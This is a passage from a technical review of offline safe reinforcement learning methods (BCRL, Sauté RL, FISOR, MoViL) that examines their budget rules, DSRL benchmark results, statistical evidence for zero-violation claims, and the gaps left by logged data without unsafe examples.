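In long episodes, the budget can grow so large that it no longer restricts the policy. With costs of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. An initial budget of 5 exceeds 100 after 299 steps without cost, and every action is admissible from then on. This happens because the discounted constraint gives late violations very little weight.

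### Why the exact remainder fails under randomness

Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state whose least future cost is 0 or to one where it is 2. Without discounting, Q_c* is 1, so a budget of 1 permits the action. A controller that tracks the exact remaining budget still has 1 left in either state. In the second state, every action has a future cost of at least 2, so no action is admissible.

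Even if the controller switches to the safest policy on the bad branch, the expected cost can still exceed the budget of 1. The controller is still allowed to incur a cost of 1 on the good branch, which would make the expected cost (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the remainder with a different quantity:

δ′ = V_c*(s′) + (δ − Q_c*(s, a))/γ

In the example, the new budget is 0 on the good branch and 2 on the bad one. Both branches have an admissible action, and the average is 1.

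The rule is easier to understand in terms of the spare budget, x = δ − V_c*(s), which is what the controller has beyond the unavoidable cost. Rearranging the update gives:

x′ = (x − [Q_c*(s, a) − V_c*(s)])/γ

Random outcomes do not affect the controller's spare budget, which shrinks only when the controller chooses an action with a higher expected cost than the safest one.

The start state can also be random. The method sets the first running budget to V_c*(s₀) + δ_init minus the average of V_c* over all start states, where δ_init is the budget for the whole task. Suppose half the voyages start in open water, with an unavoidable cost of 0, and half in traffic, with an unavoidable cost of 4. If δ_init is 3, the first group starts with a running budget of 1 and the second with 5, so both have a spare budget of 1.

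The theorem assumes that δ_init is at least the average unavoidable cost. Any policy that takes only admissible actions then always has an admissible action available at the next step. Its expected cost is at most δ from (s, δ) and at most δ_init over the whole task. The proof uses the fact that Q_c* equals the present cost plus γ times the average V_c* of the next state. The average of γδ′ over next states is therefore δ − c, so the new rule leaves the same budget on average as the exact remainder, but gives more of it to next states with higher unavoidable cost.

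This guarantee applies to the average over episodes. A controller that has had bad luck receives a larger budget, and nothing limits the cost of a single episode.

The restriction can also exclude good policies. Suppose one action has a future cost of 0 and no reward, while another has a future cost of 2 and a reward of 10. With a budget of 1, a policy that chooses each half the time meets the budget and has an expected reward of 5. The second action is inadmissible under BCRL, so the BCRL policy gets no reward. Carrara and colleagues' policy mixes actions in this way and also chooses its own next budget, but this makes the calculation harder. They prove that their update is not a contraction whenever there are at least two actions. It converged in their experiments, but they could not guarantee that it would.

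### Sauté RL: a budget that every episode must meet

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) includes the remaining budget in the state and trains the controller online. It tracks the exact remaining budget, even in stochastic systems. It changes the objective rather than ruling out actions in advance. Once the remaining budget falls below zero, the controller receives a fixed penalty at every step in place of its usual task cost.

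With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose expected task cost is finite keeps the remainder at or above zero with probability one. This requirement is much stricter than BCRL's. With a budget of 1, BCRL allows the gamble between future costs of 0 and 2, but Sauté RL would rule it out because half the episodes would exceed the budget.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which a budget on average cost and a budget on each episode's cost favour different actions. The controller has to stop as soon as an episode's cost exceeds 0.5. One action has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, so a method that limits the average cost selects it. Under the stopping rule, however, that action earns an average reward of 0.4, while the alternative earns 0.5. In a second example, the best action depends on how much budget remains,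 so no policy that depends only on the original state can be optimal.

Sootla and colleagues tested each trained policy on 100 trajectories. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, all of their method's trajectories stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO each had some that exceeded it. Zero violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, so the test can't establish safety with probability one. On a more complex robot task, a few of their method's trajectories exceeded the budget.

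In Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum test, the Lagrangian method and CPO satisfied the constraint on average, but their costs varied widely even though the test is deterministic. Both methods prioritized the task from some start positions and safety from others. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from their own controller's input, the controller left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

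The budget could also be changed after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some trajectories exceeded the budget. Drawing the budget at random between 5 and 100 during training produced safer policies than training at 60 alone.

The penalty has to be finite in practice. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories over budget, but values of 10,000 or more increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems. They acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training.

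Sauté RL does not seem to need online rollouts to track the budget, although Brahmanage and Kumar describe it as needing them. The remaining budget after a step depends only on the budget before it and the recorded cost, so a developer could assign any budget to a logged transition and calculate what remains. An offline version would still need a way to handle overvalued actions outside the data, but it would be a useful comparison with BCRL.

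Researchers have since tracked the exact remaining budget outside robotics too. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), language-model agents receive their remaining budget as text, and each turn's cost reduces it.

### Training on sampled budgets

BCRL first learns V_c and Q_c from the log with expectile regression, ignoring reward. For each logged transition, it then draws a random budget between Q_c(s, a) and the maximum possible cost, 100 in the example above, and calculates the next budget. The reward critic and the policy train on these extended transitions. A risky action stays in the data but appears only with budgets at least as large as its future cost. If that cost is 30, the action appears with budgets from 30 to 100.

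This also corrects the flaw in FISOR's reward critic, which counts rewards that the policy may not collect. BCRL's reward critic uses the estimated value of the next state and its budget, and that estimate is based only on actions that the budget permits.

The policy imitates logged actions, weighted by their reward advantage. BCRL does not check actions against Q_c at run time, because Brahmanage and Kumar found that training on admissible actions was enough. How reliably the policy keeps to admissible actions therefore depends on how well its network fits the training data.

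The benchmark tests also use a different budget rule from the theorem's. If the episode has H steps and has cost C up to step t, the controller spreads the rest of the limit evenly over the remaining steps and uses the discounted total:

δ = (δ_init − C)/(H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t))/(1 − γ)

With a limit of 20 over 500 steps, the controller starts with δ = 3.97. If it has incurred a cost of 15 by step 100, δ falls to 1.23. Bad luck therefore makes the controller more cautious, whereas the theorem's rule would raise the budget. This caution is sensible when an episode has a fixed limit, but the theorem does not apply to it. Once C exceeds the limit, δ becomes negative, and the policy has hardly any training on negative values.

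### Results in grid worlds and on DSRL

In the grid world the model is known, so Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the best policy by linear programming. The agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability p. That policy and BCRL's both stayed within the budget. BCRL's earned slightly less reward, and the gap closed as the moves became more reliable. When p was too low, no policy could meet the budget. The test supports the theory, but it involves no learning from logs.

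Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four methods on 38 DSRL tasks, using three cost limits for each task. Like BCRL, these methods allow the budget to be changed after training. CDT is a sequence model, CAPS trains several policies and switches between them, and CCAC uses a variational autoencoder, as LSPC does. The table gives average reward, then average normalized cost.

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
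|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

BCRL was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. It also trained in 7 to 18 minutes, while some of the others took two or three hours. It earned much more reward than CAPS in the MetaDrive driving tasks, but only negligibly more elsewhere.

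The averages combine the three limits, so they are weak evidence of whether a policy adjusts to each one. A policy with normalized costs of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 at the three limits averages 0.77 and counts as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%. Individual results also vary widely. On PointButton1, where a robot presses buttons among hazards, BCRL's normalized cost had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs can't be negative, at least one result must have been more than six times the limit.

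LSPC's poor results are partly due to the shorter training. With a million steps instead of 100,000 or 200,000, and with the simulator used to pick the best policy during training, its cost was within the limit on 37 tasks and 1.01 on the remaining one. An offline developer has no simulator for choosing among policies, so Brahmanage and Kumar are right to report final policies in their main comparison.

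The same concern applies to BCRL's own settings, which Brahmanage and Kumar chose by manual experiments and an automated search. On BallRun, where a ball must run without going too fast, changing the reward expectile from 0.5 to 0.6 raised normalized cost from 0.07 to 3.30, and changing the cost expectile from 0.2 to 0.3 raised it to 3.09. A developer with only logged data would have no obvious way to tell the safe setting from the unsafe ones.

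BCRL also needs an accurate cost critic. Brahmanage and Kumar stopped the critic's training early on six tasks and describe the effect on violations as minor, which is fair for all but CarCircle1 and CarCircle2. On CarCircle1, normalized cost was 2.79 after 20% of the training and 1.72 after 80%, compared with 0.50 at the end. On CarCircle2, it reached 3.36 at the halfway point.

### Ships in the Singapore Strait

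The maritime data cover about two years of tanker and cargo traffic, with roughly 125,000 trajectories and 14 million transitions at ten-second intervals. The controller's input is the last five positions, speeds and headings of its own ship and of nearby vessels, and its output is the change in position and heading. It receives a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its goal and a cost of 1 for each step that ends within 555 metres of another ship. Brahmanage and Kumar tested each of three training runs for 100 episodes on the most congested 20% of the scenarios.

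| Controller | Time within 555 m of another ship | Reached the goal | Average distance from the captain's track | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

CCAC had the fewest close encounters, but it never reached its goal and averaged about 42 knots, which is far too fast for a cargo ship. BCRL is arguably the most usable controller, but it missed the goal in 12% of episodes and came close to other ships slightly more often than CAPS did.

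The reduction from 30% to 26% is also hard to interpret because the other ships replay their recorded tracks. A real ship would react to a neighbour that took a different course, perhaps by giving way or getting closer. Coming within 555 metres also does not mean that a collision was imminent. The results are reported at only one operating point per method, so they do not show how much an operator could reduce close encounters by lowering the budget.

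### What happens at a budget of zero

At δ = 0, the region contains only the states with V_c*(s) = 0. In a deterministic system, the zero-violation constraint is therefore a special case of BCRL in theory, but Brahmanage and Kumar do not test it. The lowest limit in their benchmark runs is 10 per episode.

In practice, this again means testing whether a non-negative cost value equals zero, which is fragile. Expectile regression makes the problem worse because an expectile of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. For example, if half the logged actions in a state have a future cost of 0 and half have a future cost of 1, the expectile at BCRL's lowest setting of 0.2 is 0.2, so the state fails the test although half the actions are safe. If the regression fits exactly at every step, V_c is therefore 0 only in states from which the logged operators would never have incurred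 a cost. This is stricter than FISOR's cautious estimate, which requires about 73% of the logged actions to be safe.

The policy would also have little training at budgets near zero. If budgets range up to 100, only about 1% of the samples for a cost-free action have a budget below 1, and if the critic mistakenly estimates the action's cost at 0.05, that action never appears with a budget of zero. These effects follow from the loss function and the sampling rule; no experiment has measured them. They suggest that a developer who wants zero violations should use V_h rather than BCRL with a budget of zero.

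### Choosing between a budget and a hard constraint

An average budget suits costs that add up and that the operator can tolerate individually, such as wear on a machine or time spent near other ships. It is also the only one of the two that works when some cost is unavoidable. It is a poor fit for collisions. A budget of one collision per hundred voyages may be easy to meet, but few operators would want a controller that takes risks because some of the budget is unused.

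A hard constraint is the better specification when a single violation would be a disaster and the system can nearly always avoid it. Sauté RL's version of the budget suits damage with a known breaking point. If a component fails after five units of wear, wear must stay below five in every episode, because an average of five would still allow some episodes to reach the breaking point.

Many tasks need more than one cost budget. A ship should never collide, but it can spend some time within 555 metres of other ships. Brahmanage and Kumar extend BCRL to several costs by giving each its own budget and admitting only the actions that satisfy all of them. However, their proof that an admissible action always exists covers only a single cost and fails for two. Suppose steering left has future costs of 0 and 2, steering right has costs of 2 and 0, and both budgets are 1. The state is feasible for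 each cost separately, but neither action satisfies both budgets. To combine the two costs reliably, a method would have to estimate one while allowing only the actions that are admissible for the other.

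## What benchmark results show about zero violations

Most of the rewards and costs quoted so far come from the DSRL benchmark. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes its 38 tasks, which run in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a small robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards, and in the other five, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight shorter tasks, in which balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run down a corridor or circle a track. The remaining nine use MetaDrive, a driving simulator with three levels of road difficulty and three densities of traffic.

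To generate the logs, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task under a range of cost limits. They pooled the resulting trajectories and thinned out those with nearly the same total reward and cost. This left more than 75,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and the unsafe ones often have the highest total reward.

DSRL scores a policy on two scales:

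normalized reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalized cost = (C + ε) / (l + ε)

R and C are the policy's undiscounted total reward and cost in an episode. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task, l is the cost limit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when l is 0. A policy counts as safe if its average normalized cost is at most 1.

The score only checks whether a policy's average cost stays within the limit l, although Liu and colleagues rank safety first among their criteria and describe it as never violating a constraint. The formula could also test the hard constraint, because at l = 0 a policy scores 1 or less only if it incurs no cost. But the papers on FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL all use limits of 5 or 10. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which presents another method based on feasible regions, also counts any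 policy with a normalized cost below 1 as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* claims only empirical safety under the DSRL protocol, not satisfaction of the constraint in every state.

### FISOR's 26 tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR under stricter limits than usual. According to Koirala and colleagues, DSRL evaluations use limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Zheng and colleagues halved the lowest of these, to 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. They trained FISOR on each of 26 tasks with three random seeds and ran each trained policy for 20 episodes.

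FISOR's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, but it was reported as 0.00 on only seven: three of the speed-limit tasks, BallRun, and the circle tasks for the ball, the drone and the four-legged robot. The highest normalized cost was 0.89, or about 9 per episode against a limit of 10, on CarPush2, where a car pushes a box among hazards.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the 60 episodes on CarPush2 contained about 534 unsafe steps, but the average does not show how these were spread across the episodes. Even a reported 0.00 may be rounded. The 60 episodes could still have contained two unsafe steps if the cost limit was 10, or one if it was 5.

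Some violations may be unavoidable, because an episode can begin in an infeasible state. DSRL does not record which starting states are feasible, so a positive cost alone does not prove that the policy made a mistake. But at least most of FISOR's violations on CarRun and CarCircle were avoidable, because other methods had lower costs on the same tasks. On CarRun, FISOR had a normalized cost of 0.14, while another method in the same comparison had 0.00. On CarCircle, FISOR had 0.11 and FOCAL later had 0.00.

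Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR still struggles to reach zero violations in some cases, and they suggest two reasons. First, training applies the safety condition only at states in the dataset, so the safety argument must also assume that the data cover every state the policy will visit. Second, limited data yield only near-optimal estimates of V_h and V_r. These limitations are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that FISOR is the only method that can guarantee safety in all tasks.

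### What the baselines earned

The table gives average reward, then average normalized cost, under the limits used by Zheng and colleagues. BC imitates all the logged data, and TREBI plans safe trajectories with a diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues built the last two baselines by adding an imitation term to Sauté RL and RCRL, the online methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
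|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |
| BC | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 8 |
| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 | 5 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 13 |
| Offline Sauté | 0.32 / 4.42 | 0.42 / 5.45 | 0.13 / 3.02 | 3 |
| Offline RCRL | −0.05 / 2.31 | −0.08 / 17.13 | −0.05 / 0.27 | 13 |

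FISOR is the safest method in this comparison. On the Bullet tasks, plain imitation earned nearly twice as much reward as FISOR, but its cost was about 53 per episode, compared with 0.5 for FISOR. Some of that extra reward can be earned only by breaking the constraint, so the reward FISOR gave up unnecessarily is less than the full difference.

The comparison is fairer on tasks where a baseline also stayed within the limit. On six of these, a baseline earned more reward than FISOR, and in four cases that baseline was CDT, the sequence model. On DroneRun, CDT earned 0.58 at a normalized cost of 0.30, while FISOR earned 0.30 at 0.55. On CarRun, COptiDICE, an older budget method, earned 0.92 at a reported cost of zero, while FISOR earned 0.73 at 0.14. FISOR's caution did not make it safer on these two tasks. However, no baseline came close to repeating such results across the whole set, and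 a developer with only logged data could not have known in advance which baseline to pick for each task.

FISOR's reward was also close to zero or negative on several tasks. It scored −0.04 on the swimming robot's speed-limit task and −0.02 on CarButton1, so its average return on both tasks was below that of any trajectory in the data. A robot that barely moves will keep to a speed limit, so zero cost on the swimming task is weak evidence that FISOR found the boundary of the feasible region.

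The offline version of RCRL uses the same kind of safety value as FISOR but trains it together with the policy and a multiplier. It stayed within the limit on 13 tasks but never earned a reward above 0.02 on any of them. On CarCircle, its cost was 45 times the limit. Zheng and colleagues say that they tuned both adapted methods carefully, though developers of a new method have little incentive to make competing methods perform well. The results suggest that a worst-violation value is not enough by itself and that how it is trained matters at least as much.

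The comparison omits a simple baseline, BC-Safe, which imitates only the trajectories that satisfy the constraint. Liu and colleagues found that it met most of the safety requirements, with an average reward of 0.48 and a normalized cost of 0.84 on the Bullet tasks under the looser limits. For a method that aims at zero violations, the natural comparison would be a policy that imitates only zero-cost trajectories.

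### Later methods, and FISOR in other papers

FOCAL was tested on 26 tasks with the same limits, but with two more speed-limit tasks replacing CarPush1 and CarPush2. It stayed within the limit on all 26 and had a reported cost of 0.00 on ten, compared with seven for FISOR. On the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both had an average cost of 0.39, but FOCAL's average reward was 0.47 and FISOR's was 0.33. On MetaDrive, FOCAL had a slightly lower reward than FISOR and nearly three times the cost.

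For the 24 tasks in both papers, FOCAL's comparison table repeats the average scores from FISOR's own paper, so these are not independent results for FISOR.

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 10. On the Bullet tasks, MoViL averaged a reward of 0.56 and a normalized cost of 0.04, compared with 0.43 and 0.17 for FISOR. On MetaDrive, MoViL averaged 0.58 and 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 for FISOR. Wang and Zhang's FISOR scores differ from those in Zheng and colleagues' original table.

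Normalized costs are not comparable across different limits, so the next table converts them to average cost per episode. Every result in it covers the same 17 tasks.

| Method | Where the scores appear | Bullet reward | Bullet cost per episode | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | Zheng and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| FISOR | Wang and Zhang | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
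| FOCAL | FOCAL's paper | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| MoViL | Wang and Zhang | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

MoViL has the best averages, and on MetaDrive it has about a tenth of FOCAL's cost with much more reward. Its highest normalized cost on any task was 0.11, or about one unsafe step per episode. But if the aim is zero violations, the number of tasks with no reported cost also matters. Wang and Zhang's table shows five such tasks for MoViL and six for FISOR. MoViL's costs were low on every task, while FISOR had no reported cost on most of the Bullet tasks but much higher costs on a few others.

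One of those others is easydense, where a car drives on an easy road in heavy traffic. FISOR's normalized cost there was 1.26, which fails the test, although its own paper reports 0.25 and counts the task as safe. The gap in cost per episode is even wider, about 12.6 compared with 1.3, because the cost limit was 10 in this test and 5 in FISOR's paper. FISOR does not use the limit in training, so doubling it should have halved the normalized cost. On AntRun, the cost per episode was about 7.6, compared with 0.15 in FISOR's paper, while the reward was 0.45 in both.

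*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its own method, O3SRL, with FISOR and seven others on eight DSRL tasks. It reports that only O3SRL met the limit on all of them, so here too FISOR exceeded the limit on at least one task. The results in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) are closer to those in the original FISOR paper. The 2026 method, which adjusts a trained policy during operation, generally earned more reward than FISOR, but FISOR consistently had the lower cost.

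### Why the scores differ

Random variation in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the high cost on easydense. FOCAL's table gives FISOR a normalized cost there of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across three training runs. In cost per episode, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so Wang and Zhang's figure of 12.6 is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. A rare training failure is still possible. If two of their three runs had matched the original average, the third would have needed a cost of about 35 per episode.

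The higher reward on easydense, 0.52 compared with 0.36, suggests that the policy drove more aggressively. Zheng and colleagues found that a larger expectile or fewer candidate actions makes the policy more aggressive, so different settings could explain the result. Different versions of the simulator or the software could also explain it. Both explanations fit AntRun less well, because reward there did not change.

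Some of the gap between the two sets of FISOR scores could also arise if the reported policies were selected differently. Brahmanage and Kumar report the final policy from a training run. A researcher who instead uses the simulator to pick the best policy from a run will report lower costs.

LSPC's scores, like FISOR's, vary between papers. On AntRun, its reward was 0.15 at no reported cost in FOCAL's table and 0.94 at a cost of 14.6 per episode in Wang and Zhang's. Differences this large are greater than most of those between methods, so small leads in any of these tables deserve little weight.

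Wang and Zhang's table also seems to mix limits. CPQ's reward and cost on BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle match those in Zheng and colleagues' table to two decimal places, but that table used a limit of 5. Independent runs are unlikely to match this closely, so the scores were probably copied. If so, CPQ's cost score of 1.29 on DroneCircle, which fails the test, corresponds to a cost of about 6.5 per episode, which is within the limit of 10. The comparison between MoViL and FISOR does not depend on these entries, but they make it unclear which baselines Wang and Zhang ran themselves.

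### What 60 clean episodes establish

Suppose that none of the 60 episodes on a task contains an unsafe step. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. Sixty episodes without a violation therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the probability of a violation per episode. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of episodes would still complete all 60 without a violation 55% of the time.

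The calculation treats the episodes as trials of a single policy, but they come from three policies, each trained in a separate run and tested for 20 episodes. Twenty episodes without a violation only bound one policy's violation rate at about 14%. A developer who trains and deploys a fourth policy also faces the risk that training goes wrong. At the same level of confidence, three good runs are compatible with a training procedure that fails up to 63% of the time.

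| Evidence, with no violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 60 episodes of one policy | 4.9% of episodes |
| 20 episodes of one policy | 13.9% of episodes |
| 3 training runs | 63% of training runs |

These bounds apply to new episodes from the same simulator and the same distribution of starting states. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than one episode in a thousand would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation. Running them would take modest computation on most of these simulators, and would give much stronger evidence about a zero-violation method than adding another task with 60 episodes.

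Averaging over training runs can also hide a failure. FOCAL's normalized cost on CarGoal2 was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so the three runs can have that average and spread only if one cost was about 1.9 and the other two were close to zero. One of the three policies therefore had nearly twice the permitted cost, although the task counts as safe. In the same table, FISOR's cost on CarGoal1 was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.57, so at least one of its three policies exceeded the limit by 15% or more.

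A more suitable score would be the share of episodes without any unsafe step, reported separately for each trained policy. Tayal and colleagues reported the share of safe episodes in their obstacle test, which shows directly how often episodes violated the hard constraint.

### Evidence from outside simulation

The published evaluations of FISOR and MoViL use only simulators. Papers in this field use real systems mostly as sources of data, such as Jiang and colleagues' vehicle recordings and Brahmanage and Kumar's ship tracks.

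Yu and colleagues' trial of a slow robot among pedestrians has the clearest results of the physical tests, but their method relies on a known model of the robot, so the trial provides little evidence about FISOR. With only 30 runs, even a perfect record would have been compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%.

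## When the data never shows the boundary of safety

The DSRL logs contain many violations, but a shipping company's records contain few, because captains avoid accidents, supervisors step in when something looks wrong, and a recording may stop just before a violation. A learner trained on these records lacks examples from one side of the safety boundary, and its errors depend on which examples are missing.

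### Logs without a violation

Suppose that no recorded state is unsafe and that the labels have two values, so h = −1 in every record. FISOR's update for each transition becomes:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)(−1) + γ max{−1, V_h(s′)}

If V_h is −1 everywhere, the right side is −(1 − γ) − γ = −1. Q_h is then −1 for every logged action, so the expectile is also −1. A function that classifies every state as feasible therefore solves the recursion exactly. Tayal and colleagues write that their discounted update stops a network from classifying every state as safe or every state as unsafe, but that holds only if the labels vary. Here V_h = −1 everywhere is the correct solution for the logged labels, and because the update is a contraction, training moves towards it from any starting point.

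With these values, FISOR reduces to reward-weighted imitation. Every state satisfies V_h ≤ 0 and every logged action satisfies Q_h ≤ 0, so each action gets the weight exp(3A_r) and the policy never trains on the recovery objective. At run time, the controller still picks the candidate with the lowest Q_h out of 16, but the exact values are all −1, so the choice depends on the network's errors. MoViL similarly imitates the best trajectories, because all its labels are 1 and every action passes its check.

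This answer is right for the logged states. If the system is deterministic and each recording ran until the system was at rest in a safe state, the operator has demonstrated a way to stay safe from every state in the recording. But the answer can be wrong once the policy leaves those states. Reward weighting favours the operators who left the smallest safety margin, and small imitation errors can carry the system beyond the states they visited. V_h is probably close to −1 there too, since the network was never trained to fit any other value.

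Tabbara and Sibai measured how safe a policy becomes by imitating safe data alone. In their simple navigation task, a policy that imitated only the safe trajectories still collided in 6.4% of runs, less than a third of the rate for one that imitated all trajectories. When the controller received only images, the rates were 22% and 36%, respectively. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* acknowledges the same weakness. A policy fitted to safe transitions may still give some probability to states outside the dataset, so the method uses that policy only as a constraint during training.

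A graded h contains more information. Suppose drivers at 10 m/s brake fully at 15 or 12 metres from the wall and stop 5 or 2 metres short of it, respectively. Ignoring discounting, V_h is −5 at 15 metres and −2 at 12 metres. A straight line through these values reaches zero at 10 metres, which is the true boundary, even though nobody in the log has crashed. The extrapolation works because V_h = v²/10 − d is linear in distance and because these drivers braked fully.

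A developer can easily detect a log with no violations, because the average predicted V_h stays at −1 whatever M is. Missing violations around a single hazard are harder to notice. If the log contains many collisions with one hazard and none with another, the average can look normal even though every state around the second hazard has a value of −1.

### Crashes without recoveries

The opposite gap arises when the log contains violations but few examples of avoiding them. Suppose some drivers crash and no driver brakes harder than 2 m/s², although the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, stopping takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres at the hardest braking in the log, but only 10 metres at full braking. A crash therefore seems unavoidable from every state between 10 and 25 metres away, based on the log alone.

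The main drawback is lower reward. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² from 25 metres takes 5 seconds to reach the wall, while one who drives on for 15 metres and then brakes fully takes 3.5 seconds. The estimate also limits the car to 6.3 m/s at 10 metres from the wall, where 10 m/s is feasible.

The missing actions can still make the car less safe if it is between the two limits, for example because a gate closes 15 metres ahead. FISOR's objective is then to minimise the violation, but its policy imitates logged actions, so the car brakes at 2 m/s² and hits the gate at 6.3 m/s. The real brakes would have stopped the car with 5 metres to spare. A barrier-based filter may command harder braking, but only if it relies on a learned model's predictions for braking forces that are absent from the data.

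Some experimental set-ups create this gap by design. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), any violation ends the episode at once, so the records never include a robot leaving a hazard. The paper also filters its offline data to keep the 100 transitions before violations, on the grounds that these are the most relevant to safety. This filtering suits training a critic to recognise dangerous actions, but if FISOR trained only on such stretches, with M = 25, it would classify nearly all of their states as infeasible, unless it could join one stretch to a safe continuation from another.

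### Interventions and recordings cut short

Human supervision can hide the boundary even when the log looks complete. Suppose a controller under test proposes to coast when the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, but the supervisor brakes fully instead. A tenth of a second later, the car is about 11 metres from the wall and moving at 9.5 m/s. If the log stores the supervisor's action, the record is accurate and useful. If it stores the controller's proposal, the slowdown is recorded as an effect of coasting. After repeated interventions, coasting appears to stop the car, and Q_h gives it a value of −1.

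A recording that ends early causes a different problem. FISOR's target for the last transition contains V_h(s′), but s′ has no recorded action. The loss never fits V_h at s′, so its value there depends on what the network learned from similar states. Suppose a test engineer always stops the recording when the car reaches 8 metres at 10 m/s, and then lifts the car off the track. Without that intervention, a crash was unavoidable, but no similar state in the log has an unsafe continuation, so V_h = −1 fits all the data.

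Wang and Zhang do not count a cut at the time limit as a violation, and they protect a state three steps before the cut only in the first three sets. At the last state, MoViL relies on the network's classification, as FISOR does.

This is reasonable when recordings end at arbitrary times, because other trajectories continue from similar states. But it fails when recordings end because of danger, since most of the missing continuations are then bad. A developer who knows why each episode ended could leave the final steps before a safety stop unlabelled, as Yu and colleagues do with the steps before a collision.

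### A straight line through a curved boundary

A gap in the range of speeds can make the feasible region too large, whereas the braking-force example made it too small. Suppose the log is perfect up to 10 m/s and contains the true limits of 2.5 metres at 5 m/s and 10 metres at 10 m/s. A straight line through these two points rises by 1.5 metres per m/s, so at 20 m/s it gives a limit of 25 metres. The car needs 40 metres. If it starts full braking at 25 metres, it hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

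Between the two measured speeds, the same line slightly overestimates the stopping distance, so it errs on the safe side. At 7.5 m/s it gives 6.25 metres, while the car needs only about 5.6. Stopping distance curves upwards with speed, so the line lies above the curve between the measured points and below it outside them.

A straight line is also a realistic model of how a neural network extrapolates. FISOR's and MoViL's networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so along any direction away from the data it eventually becomes a straight line. That line might be steeper than the one in the example, but nothing in the training data makes it steeper.

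### Two environments with the same log

More training or a better network cannot remove these errors in general. Two environments can have the same start states, and the same transitions, rewards and safety labels for every state and action that the behaviour policy produces, and differ only in which unseen states are unsafe. Both environments then generate any given dataset with the same probability, so a learning algorithm has the same probability of producing any given policy in both. This remains true with unlimited data, because the behaviour policy never produces the state or action that would distinguish the environments.

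Suppose a shortcut that never appears in the data is safe in environment A and unsafe in environment B. The shortcut gives a reward of 10, and the familiar route gives 5. The two environments behave identically until the system enters the shortcut, so the trained policy takes the shortcut with the same probability p in both. If p is 20%, the policy violates the constraint in 20% of episodes in B and earns an average reward of 6 in A. Only p = 0 rules out violations in B, but the policy then earns 5 in A, half of the possible 10.

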